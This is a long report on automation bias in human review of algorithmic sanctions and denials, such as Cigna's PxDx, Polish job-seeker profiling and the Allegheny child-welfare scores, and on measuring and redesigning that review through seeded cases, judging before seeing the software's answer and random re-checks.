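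If a doctor spends all her hours on four-minute cases and takes six minutes over each, this formula gives her a score of 4 ÷ 6, or 67 per cent. Day's managers told her to reach at least 70 per cent or risk losing her job. She asked how Cigna measured quality and how often it reversed doctors' decisions on appeal, but said nobody would tell her. Under such a system, the extra time a reviewer takes to catch a mistake lowers her score, and she gets no credit for catching it.

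Day caught several errors by nurses. In one case, a nurse had recommended refusing an ultrasound of the neck, but the patient had injured a hip. In another, the nurse had entered a mother's name in place of her newborn baby's. Day chose which examples to describe, but a doctor who reads the file finds errors like these, while one who copies the nurse's conclusion is likely to miss them.

Day and another former Cigna doctor said that colleagues called copying a nurse's denial "click and close". Because the nurse had already written the denial, agreeing took much less work than writing something new. Cigna said that it was unaware of the term and forbids doctors to rubber-stamp denials. It also argued that approvals are quicker because denials require more checks and a letter. One former doctor said that denials were quicker because the letter's wording was already there. Cigna called Day a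 disgruntled former employee, and said that handle times were averages and that it didn't pay doctors according to their speed. But Day's manager had written to her in 2019 that case volume was a factor in raises and bonuses.

Where reviewers must give written reasons only when they disagree, as in Poland and at the Home Office, each disagreement also takes time that the reviewer could spend on other cases. She may expect more blame for leniency than for harshness, too. Suppose an immigration official lets a man exchange his ankle tag for a handheld tracker, and he disappears. Her manager can look up who made the decision and ask her to justify it. If she keeps the tag on a man who would never have run away, nothing prompts anyone to look at the file. The man may complain, but a different official may handle the complaint, and she may never hear about it. The records don't show how often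 fear of blame changes a decision. The closest evidence is the Polish counsellors' worry about their supervisors, although it concerned any change that someone might later question.

Under these conditions, it may be sensible for a reviewer to approve the software's proposals even when she doubts them. The opinion article *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) makes this argument about targets and hierarchy in public offices. Spatola, a social psychologist, draws partly on his own experiments. If he is right, warning staff about automation bias won't help much while their targets stay the same.

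### When the software may simply be right

As in Nadia's case, a low override rate may only mean that the software is usually right, so Poland's rate of 0.58 per cent doesn't by itself prove that review was nominal. If one in 200 profiles had been wrong, counsellors could have corrected every mistake at that rate.

Reviewers can't have stopped more wrong proposals than they rejected, so if the error rate is known, the override rate sets an upper limit on the share of errors they caught. If 10 per cent of the Polish profiles had been wrong, the counsellors' overrides could have corrected at most 5.8 per cent of the mistakes. Calculating this limit requires evidence of errors from outside the review.

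| System | Type | Period and number of cases | Time per case | Override rate | Independent evidence of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish profiling | Close analogue | 2014 to 2019, nationwide | 5.2-minute interview on average in December 2014 | 0.58 per cent | A state audit criticised the tool but gave no share of wrong profiles |
| IPIC | Partly sanctions | Piloted in 2016; number not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None in the disclosed documents |
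| Ankle-tag reviews | Close analogue | 1,768 reviews in 12 weeks of 2023 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None in the disclosed documents |
| Cigna's PxDx | Close analogue | More than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022 | 1.2 seconds on average, according to internal documents | Not published | One denial overturned by an outside doctor |

The Cigna denial in the last row concerned Nick van Terheyden, whose doctor had ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside doctor finally decided that the test had been necessary. The first denial may have been a formality, but the second doctor apparently looked at the records, so more time for each case would not have prevented the second denial.

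One case can't give an error rate for 300,000. There are broader figures for Cigna's plans under Medicare Advantage, the private version of the US public health insurance for older people. Patients appealed about one in five refusals to approve treatment in advance and won about 80 per cent of those appeals, according to a congressional letter that ProPublica reported, so about 16 per cent of all such refusals were overturned. But these figures cover a different process from PxDx, and the committee's chair suggested only that PxDx might have similar results. Her committee asked Cigna how many PxDx denials patients had appealed and won.

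The Australian benefit officials spoke to job seekers before deciding, but Cigna's doctors reportedly had no patient records to consult. They would have had little reason to disagree with the list even if many of its denials were wrong.

Public bodies could settle some of this by publishing the figures they already hold. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, propose observing people who work with AI systems and surveying them about how often they override the systems. Surveys would help where no logs exist, but reviewers may not remember or admit how often they simply clicked "accept". Logs like IPIC's avoid that problem, but the Home Office would still have to check a sample of the accepted recommendations to see how many were wrong.

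## Experiments on how people check machine recommendations

Records of working systems rarely show how many of the proposals that reviewers accepted were wrong. In an experiment, researchers insert wrong recommendations deliberately, so they can count how many of them participants catch. They can also give the same task to a second group without the software to find out whether the software caused the mistakes. But the participants are often students or online volunteers, and no one loses benefits because of their mistakes.

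### Students in a flight simulator

Much of the early research on automation bias concerned pilots, who were handing over more of their work to computers. The psychologists Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published an influential experiment in 1999 that distinguished two kinds of mistake. People make an omission error when they overlook a problem because the software didn't flag it. They make a commission error when they follow a wrong recommendation without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

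A benefits official makes a commission error if she approves a suspension because the software proposed it, even though the claimant's payslips are in the file. She makes an omission error if she overlooks a letter from the claimant's doctor because the software didn't flag it.

Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge moved into its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

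Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the six the aid didn't announce | 2.44 (41 per cent) | 0.18 (3 per cent) |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 (65 per cent) | Not applicable |
| Correct responses, out of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

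The aid improved the students' overall performance because it was usually right, but it also led them to miss events that students without it almost always noticed. An office that introduces software could therefore see its average accuracy rise while imposing wrong sanctions that its staff would not have imposed before.

The students followed the aid even though they didn't think it was infallible. On average, they estimated that it announced 81 per cent of events, when it actually announced 94 per cent. Those who felt that the aid had let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. They reported this feeling after the task, however, so some may have been explaining their mistakes.

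Pilots did no better in another simulation, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). A warning system falsely indicated an engine fire, and nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, although the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of a fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. They knew the right procedure but hadn't followed it, much like the hiring manager in the British regulator's example, who had been trained to review every score.

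Skitka also tested remedies on 144 students, who worked either alone or in pairs. Some received a "Verify" prompt with every instruction from the aid. Some learned in training that they must check each instruction, and others learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

Only the training about the two kinds of error clearly helped, reducing commission errors to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 after the normal training. A second person made no measurable difference, and nothing reduced omission errors. The training result gives some support to the EU AI Act's requirement that overseers be aware of automation bias, but the students who had learned about it still followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions. The lack of improvement with a second person gives an agency reason to doubt that a second signature will make a weak review reliable. However, the partner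 also had arithmetic problems to solve and might have done better without them.

### Attention and divided work

The best-known explanation of these results is that people have limited attention and direct it where they think it is needed. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and concluded that people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention. They found the problem among both experts and beginners, and simple practice didn't remove it.

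The flight simulator experiment fits this account, because the joystick needed constant attention while the aid seemed to be monitoring the gauges. A benefits official may face a similar choice between checking a suspension and answering the next call, and she will probably answer the call if the software has been right all morning.

An official may follow a wrong recommendation for any of three reasons. Suppose a program proposes a late-filing penalty for Marta, whose hospital letter is in the file. The official may never open the letter, may skim it without taking in the dates, or may read it but trust the program more. An office that logs which documents its officials open would detect only the first failure.

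### Missing what is rare

Reviewers also have difficulty spotting errors when their software is usually right, a problem psychologists first studied in visual search. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools in pictures made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. People missed a larger share of the tools when few of the pictures contained one. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect, and it also matters for people who search luggage for knives or mammograms for tumours.

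Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, describes two likely causes of missed targets. When targets are rare, people need stronger evidence before they report one, and they give up sooner if they haven't found anything. Some misses also seem to be hasty responses, since people in other experiments caught mistakes when they could correct their last answer.

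Wrong proposals are the rare targets for someone reviewing sanctions. If 490 of the 500 proposals on her list are right, she has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one and may stop looking once the name and amount seem plausible.

The effect also appears in professional work. HealthManagement's *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's breast cancer screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a separate session, where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers in the clinic but only 12 per cent in the separate session. The rarity of cancer in the clinic may not explain the whole difference, because the calmer setting of the separate session may also have helped. An office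 could seed cases in the same way to test its reviewers.

An office is still better off with more accurate software, even if its reviewers then miss a larger share of the mistakes. Suppose that 500 of every 1,000 proposals are wrong and reviewers miss 12 per cent of the mistakes, so 60 wrong sanctions go out. The office then buys software that gets only ten in 1,000 wrong, and reviewers miss 30 per cent of those, so three wrong sanctions go out. The miss rates are borrowed from the radiologists, but similar figures would lead to the same conclusion. The low-prevalence effect does undermine an agency's claim that human sign-off will catch the few mistakes the software still makes.

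An average catch rate may also hide the kinds of error that reviewers rarely catch. In data from a screening game, players spotted 92 per cent of illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A parking reviewer might similarly catch most misread plates, which she sees every day, but often miss a disabled driver's paper permit, which she sees once a month.

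### Machine advice and stereotypes

A person may also follow software because she would follow any expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested this in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made a simulated personnel decision at a school, with advice that supposedly came from either an algorithm or a human expert. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the human expert, and a repeat of the experiment with civil servants had the same result.

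Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no evidence of automation bias, but their test measured only whether people defer more to software than to an experienced colleague. An official who approved every proposal from both would show no bias towards the machine, but would also fail to stop any wrong sanctions.

The researchers also asked whether people are more willing to follow advice that matches a stereotype. In an experiment with members of the public, participants followed negative advice more readily when it concerned a teacher with a minority background, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants didn't show this pattern. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the civil servants'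 result might not hold in another country or after memories of the scandal fade.

Green and Chen (2019) found a similar pattern in an American experiment in which people estimated whether defendants would reoffend. The algorithm influenced participants more when it predicted high risk for a Black defendant or low risk for a white one. If the same holds for sanctions, reviewers would be least likely to catch mistakes about people they already suspect.

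For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from AI systems, some of which discriminated. The professionals were about as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one.

Discrimination is particularly hard to catch when officials sign off on one case at a time. Suppose software proposes suspending benefits more often for claimants with foreign names than for other claimants whose records are equally incomplete. An official who sees only one flagged file will find a real gap in the record. To notice the discrimination, she would need to see the files of people the software didn't flag, or figures for a large number of claimants.

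### Judging before or after the machine

Reviewers usually see the software's answer before they form their own view. That answer may act as an anchor, a starting point from which people don't move far enough. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether having people judge first helps.

The researchers recruited 150 people in Spain through an online platform. Each person read three criminal cases with seven witness statements, and was told that an AI system had rated the defendant's probability of guilt as high or low. The researchers had invented the ratings. The first two ratings agreed with the witnesses, and the third contradicted them.

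One group saw the AI's rating first and could confirm or change it, then gave their own judgment on a separate screen. The other group gave their own judgment first and then confirmed or changed the AI's rating. The table shows how each group did on the case the AI got wrong.

| | AI rating first | Own judgment first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in their own judgment | 28 of 76 (37 per cent) | 49 of 74 (66 per cent) |
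| Correct when confirming or changing the AI's rating | 26 of 76 (34 per cent) | 32 of 74 (43 per cent) |
| Accepted the AI's wrong rating | 15 of 76 (20 per cent) | 10 of 74 (14 per cent) |

Judging first helped people reach the right answer, but many abandoned it once they saw the AI's rating. The remaining difference between the groups was small enough to be due to chance.

Few people accepted the AI's wrong rating outright, but most still gave a wrong answer. This was possible because they could choose high, medium or low. Someone who read seven statements pointing to innocence and then saw a high rating from the AI could choose "medium", which matched neither the AI's rating nor the evidence. A reviewer who can only approve or reject a fine has no middle option, and the experiment doesn't show which of the two the people who chose "medium" would have picked.

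Agudo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 260 Spanish speakers from several countries, using nine cases with clearer evidence, three of which the AI got wrong. When the evidence in those three cases pointed to innocence, people who judged before seeing the AI's rating put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, and those who saw the rating first put it at 28. When the evidence pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. But only about 30 per cent of each group gave the right answer in all three cases when they confirmed or changed the rating.

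In the first experiment, people who saw the AI's rating beforehand were more accurate when the rating was right. This benefit disappeared in the second experiment, perhaps because the evidence was now clear enough that people didn't need help. Many parking and benefits cases are less clear, so an office that hides the software's answer could lose some useful advice.

Earlier results had been more encouraging. According to Agudo and colleagues, Green and Chen found in a second experiment that people predicted defendants' behaviour most accurately when they made their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's. In another study, people predicted reoffending, then saw a computer's prediction and could change their answer, which they did in only a minority of cases. They knew that the computer was right 68 per cent of the time, which may have made them sceptical, whereas the participants in Agudo's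 experiments didn't know how often the AI was wrong.

Agudo and colleagues modelled their screens on RisCanvi, software that Catalan prison officials use to assess the risk of reoffending. The officials disagree with it only 3.2 per cent of the time. This figure cannot be compared directly with the volunteers' compliance because it covers all of RisCanvi's assessments, while the experiments measured compliance only when the AI was wrong.

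### Call screeners who caught wrong scores

Some of the strongest evidence that people can catch a machine's mistakes comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers on its child welfare hotline decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20, based on the chance that a child will later be taken into care or be the subject of another report.

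The county later discovered that a technical fault had made the software miscalculate some of the scores, for example by reading some entries in families' records as zero. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. The workers were trained staff dealing with real children, although this was not an experiment, since nobody assigned the wrong scores at random.

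The workers used the tool but didn't follow it blindly. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58 per cent of the cases it would have placed in its highest-risk category, and afterwards they investigated 71 per cent. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher, but about 30 per cent of the others.

These decisions also seem to have been sound. Among the investigated cases in that range, social workers went on to offer services to more than half of the families whose scores were too low, but to only 15 per cent of the others.

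The result is less reassuring for sanctions, because the workers were better at noticing scores that were too low. A score that is too low can leave a child in danger. A wrong sanction is more like a score that is too high, which can send an investigator to a family that doesn't need one. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers corrected scores that were too high only in the highest range.

In that range, the tool could label a case a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop it. Workers still investigated only 66 per cent of the labelled cases. When the label was a mistake, they investigated 57 per cent and dropped the other 43 per cent, even though dropping a case took extra effort. Some of those investigations may have been justified by what the caller said, so 43 per cent isn't exactly the share of mistakes that workers caught.

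In this study, a correct score is the one the tool would have given without the fault, whether or not that score was right about the child. Workers who disagreed with a wrong score had often reached the same conclusion that a working tool would have, but that doesn't show how well they would have caught mistakes in the tool's underlying method.

De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't test why the workers did so well, but they suggest that several features of the job may have helped. Most of those features are missing when a Dutch parking officer reviews scan-car images from an office.

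| | Call screener | Remote parking reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence the software didn't use | The caller's account of what happened | Surrounding photographs, but no account from the driver |
| Access to original records | Full county records, including entries the tool had misread | The registered colour and model, and often the car's parking or fine history |
| Time | Enough to look through the records | Reportedly a few seconds per image |
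| Experience without the software | Had made these decisions before the tool arrived | Depends on whether the officer used to patrol on foot |
| Role of the software's output | One factor among several | The missing parking right is usually the reason for the fine |

The first two rows probably matter most. If the tool overlooked a family's earlier contact with child services, the worker could find it in the records or hear about it from the caller. A parking reviewer who suspects that a driver was unloading has no similar way to check, even if she spends longer on the photographs.

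The workers had learned to read the county's records before they had a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. An office could get worse at catching mistakes as its careful reviewers retire, even if its rules and software stay the same.

### Advice from language models

Unlike a risk score, which is only a number, a language model's advice can include a persuasive explanation. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested doctors in Pakistan who had completed training in AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. The researchers gave one group correct advice on every case and planted errors in the other group's advice on three cases.

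The doctors who received the wrong advice made less accurate diagnoses. This shows that trained professionals don't always catch a language model's mistakes, but it doesn't measure precisely how far the advice misled them. The other group had good advice in all six cases, so part of the difference may be due to good advice helping that group. A third group with no advice would have made it possible to separate the two effects.

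*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews related research on generative AI. People have treated fluent writing or citations as a sign that an answer is accurate. Experienced programmers supervising AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, have assumed that an agent would follow its plan. People who repeatedly approve an agent's requests may also stop paying close attention, which researchers call approval fatigue.

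Suppose a language model drafts the reasons for stopping a claimant's benefit. It writes that she "left the country on 4 May and has provided no evidence of return", and cites the correct regulation. An official may check the date and the regulation and find both right. But the draft omits the fact that nobody asked her for evidence. The written reasons will also look like the result of careful human review, which could make a nominal review harder for a court or regulator to detect.

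Mitchell and colleagues also argue that supervising AI gradually weakens the skills that supervision requires. Their paper relies entirely on other people's studies, some of which concern essay writing or programming, so it is uncertain how quickly a benefits official would lose the ability to assess a claim. The argument still strengthens De-Arteaga and colleagues' doubt about call screeners who have never worked without a score.

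### Applying the results to sanctions

Hardly any of this research tested people who approve sanctions. Each result's relevance to an agency depends on who took part and how closely their task resembled the agency's own.

| Research | Participants | What probably applies to sanction review | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka | Students | Software that is usually right can create new errors | A new task, with a joystick competing for attention |
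| Wolfe and colleagues and later search studies | Volunteers, players and radiologists | Reviewers miss a larger share of mistakes when mistakes are rare | People searched images, while many officials read files |
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | Members of the public and civil servants | People may defer to human and machine advice alike | A simulated decision, and a recent scandal |
| Joint Research Centre | Human resources and banking professionals | Reviewers may not stop discrimination | Hiring and lending rather than sanctions |
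| Agudo and colleagues | Online volunteers | A wrong recommendation can change a judgment that was right | Unfamiliar cases, and an AI that was wrong a third of the time |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Child welfare staff at work | People can catch errors when they have independent information | No random assignment, and less success with scores that were too high |
| Qazi and colleagues | Doctors | Professional training doesn't prevent people from following wrong advice | Written cases, and no group without advice |

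An agency can't apply these percentages to its own officials. For example, the fact that students followed 65 per cent of wrong instructions in a flight simulator doesn't mean that officials will approve 65 per cent of wrong sanctions. The low-prevalence effect applies most directly to parking and traffic reviewers, who also search images for something unusual. De-Arteaga and colleagues' study is the closest match for officials who read files, since the call screeners did similar work over many months.

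Trained officials could catch more mistakes than the students in laboratory experiments did, or fewer. They may notice things that students miss, but they may also have worked for years under pressures that the students didn't face. The students in Skitka's first experiment did only eight trials of just over eight minutes each, with a five-minute break halfway through. They didn't have to explain to a manager why they had rejected a recommendation, or meet a target the next morning.

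## Measuring and redesigning human review

Unlike the researchers in these experiments, an office that reviews real sanctions doesn't know which proposals are wrong. It usually knows only its override rate, which can be the same whether the review is careful or useless.

Let e be the share of proposed sanctions that are wrong, d the catch rate, and f the share of correct proposals that reviewers wrongly stop. Then:

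override rate = ed + (1 − e)f

The first part is the mistaken sanctions that reviewers stop, and the second is the correct ones they stop. In the table, three invented offices each handle 100,000 proposals.

| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals (e) | 10,000 (10%) | 1,000 (1%) | 10,000 (10%) |
| Catch rate (d) | 10% | 100% | 1% |
| Correct proposals stopped (f) | 0% | 0% | 1% |
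| Override rate | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong sanctions that go out | 9,000 | 0 | 9,900 |

Office B's reviewers catch every error, and Office C's reject one proposal in 100 at random. All three offices can truthfully report 1,000 overrides. Setting a target for overrides wouldn't help, because the quickest way to meet it is to reject proposals at random, as Office C does.

Outcome data don't always show whether reviewers are approving wrong decisions either. Agudo and colleagues report that Catalan prison officials rarely disagree with RisCanvi, although only 18 per cent of the inmates it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. This doesn't prove that officials approve mostly wrong ratings, because "high risk" doesn't mean that someone will certainly reoffend, and 18 per cent could still be well above the average for all inmates. Before anyone can calculate a catch rate, they have to decide what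 counts as a wrong rating. This is easier for many sanctions, since a driver either had a right to park or didn't.

### Planting cases with a known answer

An office can measure the catch rate with seeded cases. Marta's tax office could take an old file in which a hospital stay excused the late return, change the name and dates, and put it in the queue as a proposed penalty. The system must identify the file as a test so that no notice goes out if the reviewer approves the penalty.

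Suppose the office plants 200 wrong proposals and reviewers stop 60. The catch rate is 30 per cent, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way. If the override rate on real cases is 1.5 per cent and reviewers never stop a correct penalty, the share of wrong proposals is 1.5 ÷ 30, or 5 per cent. Of 100,000 proposals, 5,000 are wrong. Reviewers stop 1,500, and the other 3,500 are issued as penalties. Allowing for the margin of error, the number of wrong penalties issued is between about 2,700 and 4,800.

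This estimate depends heavily on f being zero. If reviewers also stop 1 per cent of correct proposals, the same figures imply that only about 1.7 per cent of proposals are wrong and that about 1,200 wrong penalties go out. Correct proposals so outnumber wrong ones that even a small f accounts for most of the overrides. The office can estimate f by sampling the penalties its reviewers rejected and checking how many were correct.

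An agency needs both d, the share of wrong proposals that reviewers reject, and f, the share of correct proposals they reject, to judge any change to its review. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a paper on language models that check other systems' work, explains why with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. Reviewers can catch more wrong proposals either by getting better at telling them from correct ones or by becoming more suspicious and rejecting more of both. If 5,000 of 100,000 proposals are wrong, and a warning poster raises d from 30 to 40 per cent and f from 0 to 5 per cent, reviewers stop 500 more wrong penalties but also 4,750 more correct ones.

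The seeds also have to match the mistakes that really occur. Suppose a parking office plants 100 misread plates and 100 cases with a disabled permit hidden in the photograph. Reviewers catch 90 of the misread plates and ten of the hidden permits, so the overall catch rate is 50 per cent. If nine in ten real mistakes involve hidden permits, reviewers catch only 18 per cent of real mistakes. With an override rate of 1.5 per cent and f at zero, the office would then estimate 1,500 wrong fines when the actual number is about 6,800. Building seeds from successful objections makes this problem more likely, because it leaves out the mistakes that nobody contested.

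Some cases have no agreed answer, which makes them poor seeds. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of hiring software whose provider treats it as fair if minority candidates are selected at a rate at least 80 per cent of that of the most successful group. It is unclear whether the employer's overseer has to accept that definition, and therefore whether she has missed an error. Two tax officials might similarly disagree about whether caring for a dying father excuses a late return. Seeds work best where the facts and the law are beyond dispute, so a good result shows that reviewers catch clear mistakes but is little evidence of their judgment in hard cases. The answer must also come from the law and not the program's own rules, as the Australian benefit cancellations showed.

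### Fake guns in airport luggage

Airports already use seeded cases on a large scale. Their X-ray machines insert stored images of guns, knives and bombs into pictures of real luggage, a method called threat image projection. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes three purposes for the method. It counteracts the tendency to miss rare targets by showing screeners threats more often, gives them feedback on their performance that real luggage seldom provides, and identifies those who miss too many threats. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

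Screeners catch most of the fake items. Earlier studies found hit rates of about 80 or 90 per cent, and the rate was 88 per cent at the European airport where Riz à Porta and colleagues took their images. They asked 51 professional screeners to rate how realistic 600 of these images looked. After correcting for how they picked the sample, they found that 34 per cent showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene. A gun might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. These problems affected 65 per cent of images with loose items in a tray but only 8 per cent of those with a bag.

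If screeners learn to look for these flaws, they can score well without getting better at finding real weapons. A benefits office would have the same problem if its invented claimants all had empty payment histories. Seeding also makes mistakes more common and keeps reviewers alert, so an office that tests its staff for one month can't assume they will catch as much during the other eleven.

Mitchell and colleagues propose using missed seeds to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also suggest watching whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, and whether a reviewer stops asking for more information when more is at stake. They warn that this is workplace surveillance, that managers could use the data for other purposes, and that people learn to satisfy a measure once it matters to them. There are also often too few seeds to rank individual reviewers. A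 reviewer who catches six of 20 seeds has a catch rate of 30 per cent, with a margin of error of about 20 points.

### Deciding before seeing the proposal

One way to raise the catch rate is to hide the software's answer until the official has formed her own. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested this on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 75 per cent of the time.

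Some people saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first. Depending on the design, they had to answer before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button if they wanted it. The table shows how often people found the right ingredient.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Designs that made people think first |
|---|---|---|---|
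| Right on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

The three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice without lowering overall accuracy, but on questions where the AI was wrong, people with no AI still did much better. No design was clearly better than the others, and participants found them more complex than ordinary advice. The improvement when the AI was wrong was clearest among people who enjoy effortful thinking, so some reviewers could hardly benefit even if the average improves.

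As Agudo's experiments showed, someone who has judged a case correctly may still defer to the software's answer when she sees it. An office can prevent this by never showing her the answer. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a procedure in which a person and an AI decide separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. The researchers simulated this procedure using more than 41,000 judgments from ten existing datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and predicting rearrests.

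The procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate overall than giving people the AI's advice, because the AI was right in 77 per cent of cases. But when the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate. People who saw wrong advice that contradicted their own correct answer kept that answer 80 per cent of the time, while the second person in the new procedure rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47 per cent of the time. An office that chose its procedure by overall accuracy might therefore choose the one that lets more wrong sanctions through.

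An agency could instead change the rule for disagreements, and drop or investigate every sanction that the first official wouldn't have imposed. It would issue fewer wrong sanctions, but more people who had broken the rules would go unsanctioned. Either version takes a lot of staff time, because an official must decide every case from scratch. Under Berger and colleagues' version, a second person would also have to decide 22 to 49 per cent of the cases.

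### Reasons for approval as well as refusal

Approving is easier than refusing when only refusals need explaining, as at the Home Office. Requiring a reason for every decision removes that advantage and may also make reviewers look for something to write. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) lists giving reasons for accepting or rejecting advice among the methods that have reduced over-reliance in earlier research, but warns that too much friction can tire people and make them perform worse. This research wasn't about officials approving sanctions, so it gives only indirect support.

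Writing a reason for each of 100,000 decisions would take about 830 hours at 30 seconds per reason. Reviewers could avoid most of this work by pasting "no excuse on file" into every box. A more specific question is harder to answer without reading the file. If the form includes the question "Which document shows that the family has left the country?", an official whose only evidence is a missing return flight will notice that she has no such document. The office could check a few dozen answers a month against the files.

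### Deciding a random sample again

An office can also give a random sample of approved sanctions to a second official, who decides each one without seeing the software's proposal or the first official's decision. This measures how many wrong sanctions go out, though it doesn't stop the first one. It also checks the estimate from seeded cases. In the tax example, 3,500 of the 98,500 penalties issued were wrong, or about 3.6 per cent, so a sample of 500 should contain about 18 wrong ones. If the second official finds 60, the seeded cases were probably too easy.

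The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends that Dutch municipalities track this percentage, which statisticians call the false discovery rate. Suppliers of detection systems often quote instead the share of innocent people whom the system wrongly flags. In the authority's illustration, that share is only 0.2 per cent for scan cars, because nearly everyone they scan has paid. This low figure makes the process look almost perfect even though a far larger share of the fines are wrong.

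If the second official sees only the file her colleague saw, such as photographs of a parked car, she will also miss the driver carrying boxes into a shop. Someone would therefore have to ask the owners what happened in a sample of cases, including owners who paid without complaint. That might take half an hour per case, or 250 hours for 500 cases. If reviewers took turns doing this, they would also get the regular practice without AI that Mitchell and colleagues recommend to keep their skills from fading.

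### Sending someone to look

The Dutch hybrid model, which sends an officer to the parked car only in doubtful cases, costs much less than visiting every car, but there are no figures on how many wrong fines it prevents. The officer has to arrive quickly, because a driver who was unloading may be gone after 20 minutes, and the officer then can't confirm that she was unloading.

The model depends on reviewers admitting doubt, which software may discourage. In the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people could answer a question or suspend judgment. They suspended judgment about 36 per cent of the time in the first studies when no AI was available, and almost never when they could ask one. Offering money for accuracy didn't restore their willingness to suspend judgment. A remote reviewer with the software's answer on her screen may similarly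 feel that she ought to know, though the participants weren't parking officers.

A municipality could therefore make some visits compulsory instead of letting the reviewer decide on all of them. It might send an officer whenever the scan car photographs a van outside a shop during delivery hours, and to one in 100 other cars, chosen at random. The random visits would reveal the kinds of mistakes that reviewers don't suspect. A benefits office can check more cheaply by telephoning a claimant before it stops her payment.

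### Minimum times and smaller caseloads

Reviewers under time pressure may rely more on the software. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared the estimates experts made from pathology images on their own with those they gave after seeing an AI's estimate. On average, their final answers were about halfway between their first estimates and the AI's. The AI influenced them more when they were short of time.

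Disabling the "approve" button for the first 60 seconds after a proposal appears, for example, would give a reviewer time to check it but no particular reason to, and she could spend the minute looking at her phone. The 30-second wait in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment isn't good evidence for such a timer, because participants there waited before they saw the AI's answer and so had a reason to work out their own.

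Capping the number of cases per reviewer avoids the problem of reviewers letting a minute pass idly. The cap works only if the software is not allowed to propose more sanctions than the reviewers can handle. Otherwise a queue builds up, and managers will want to clear it. At five minutes per case, 100,000 cases a year would need five to six full-time reviewers, and an office that can't pay for them would have to propose fewer sanctions.

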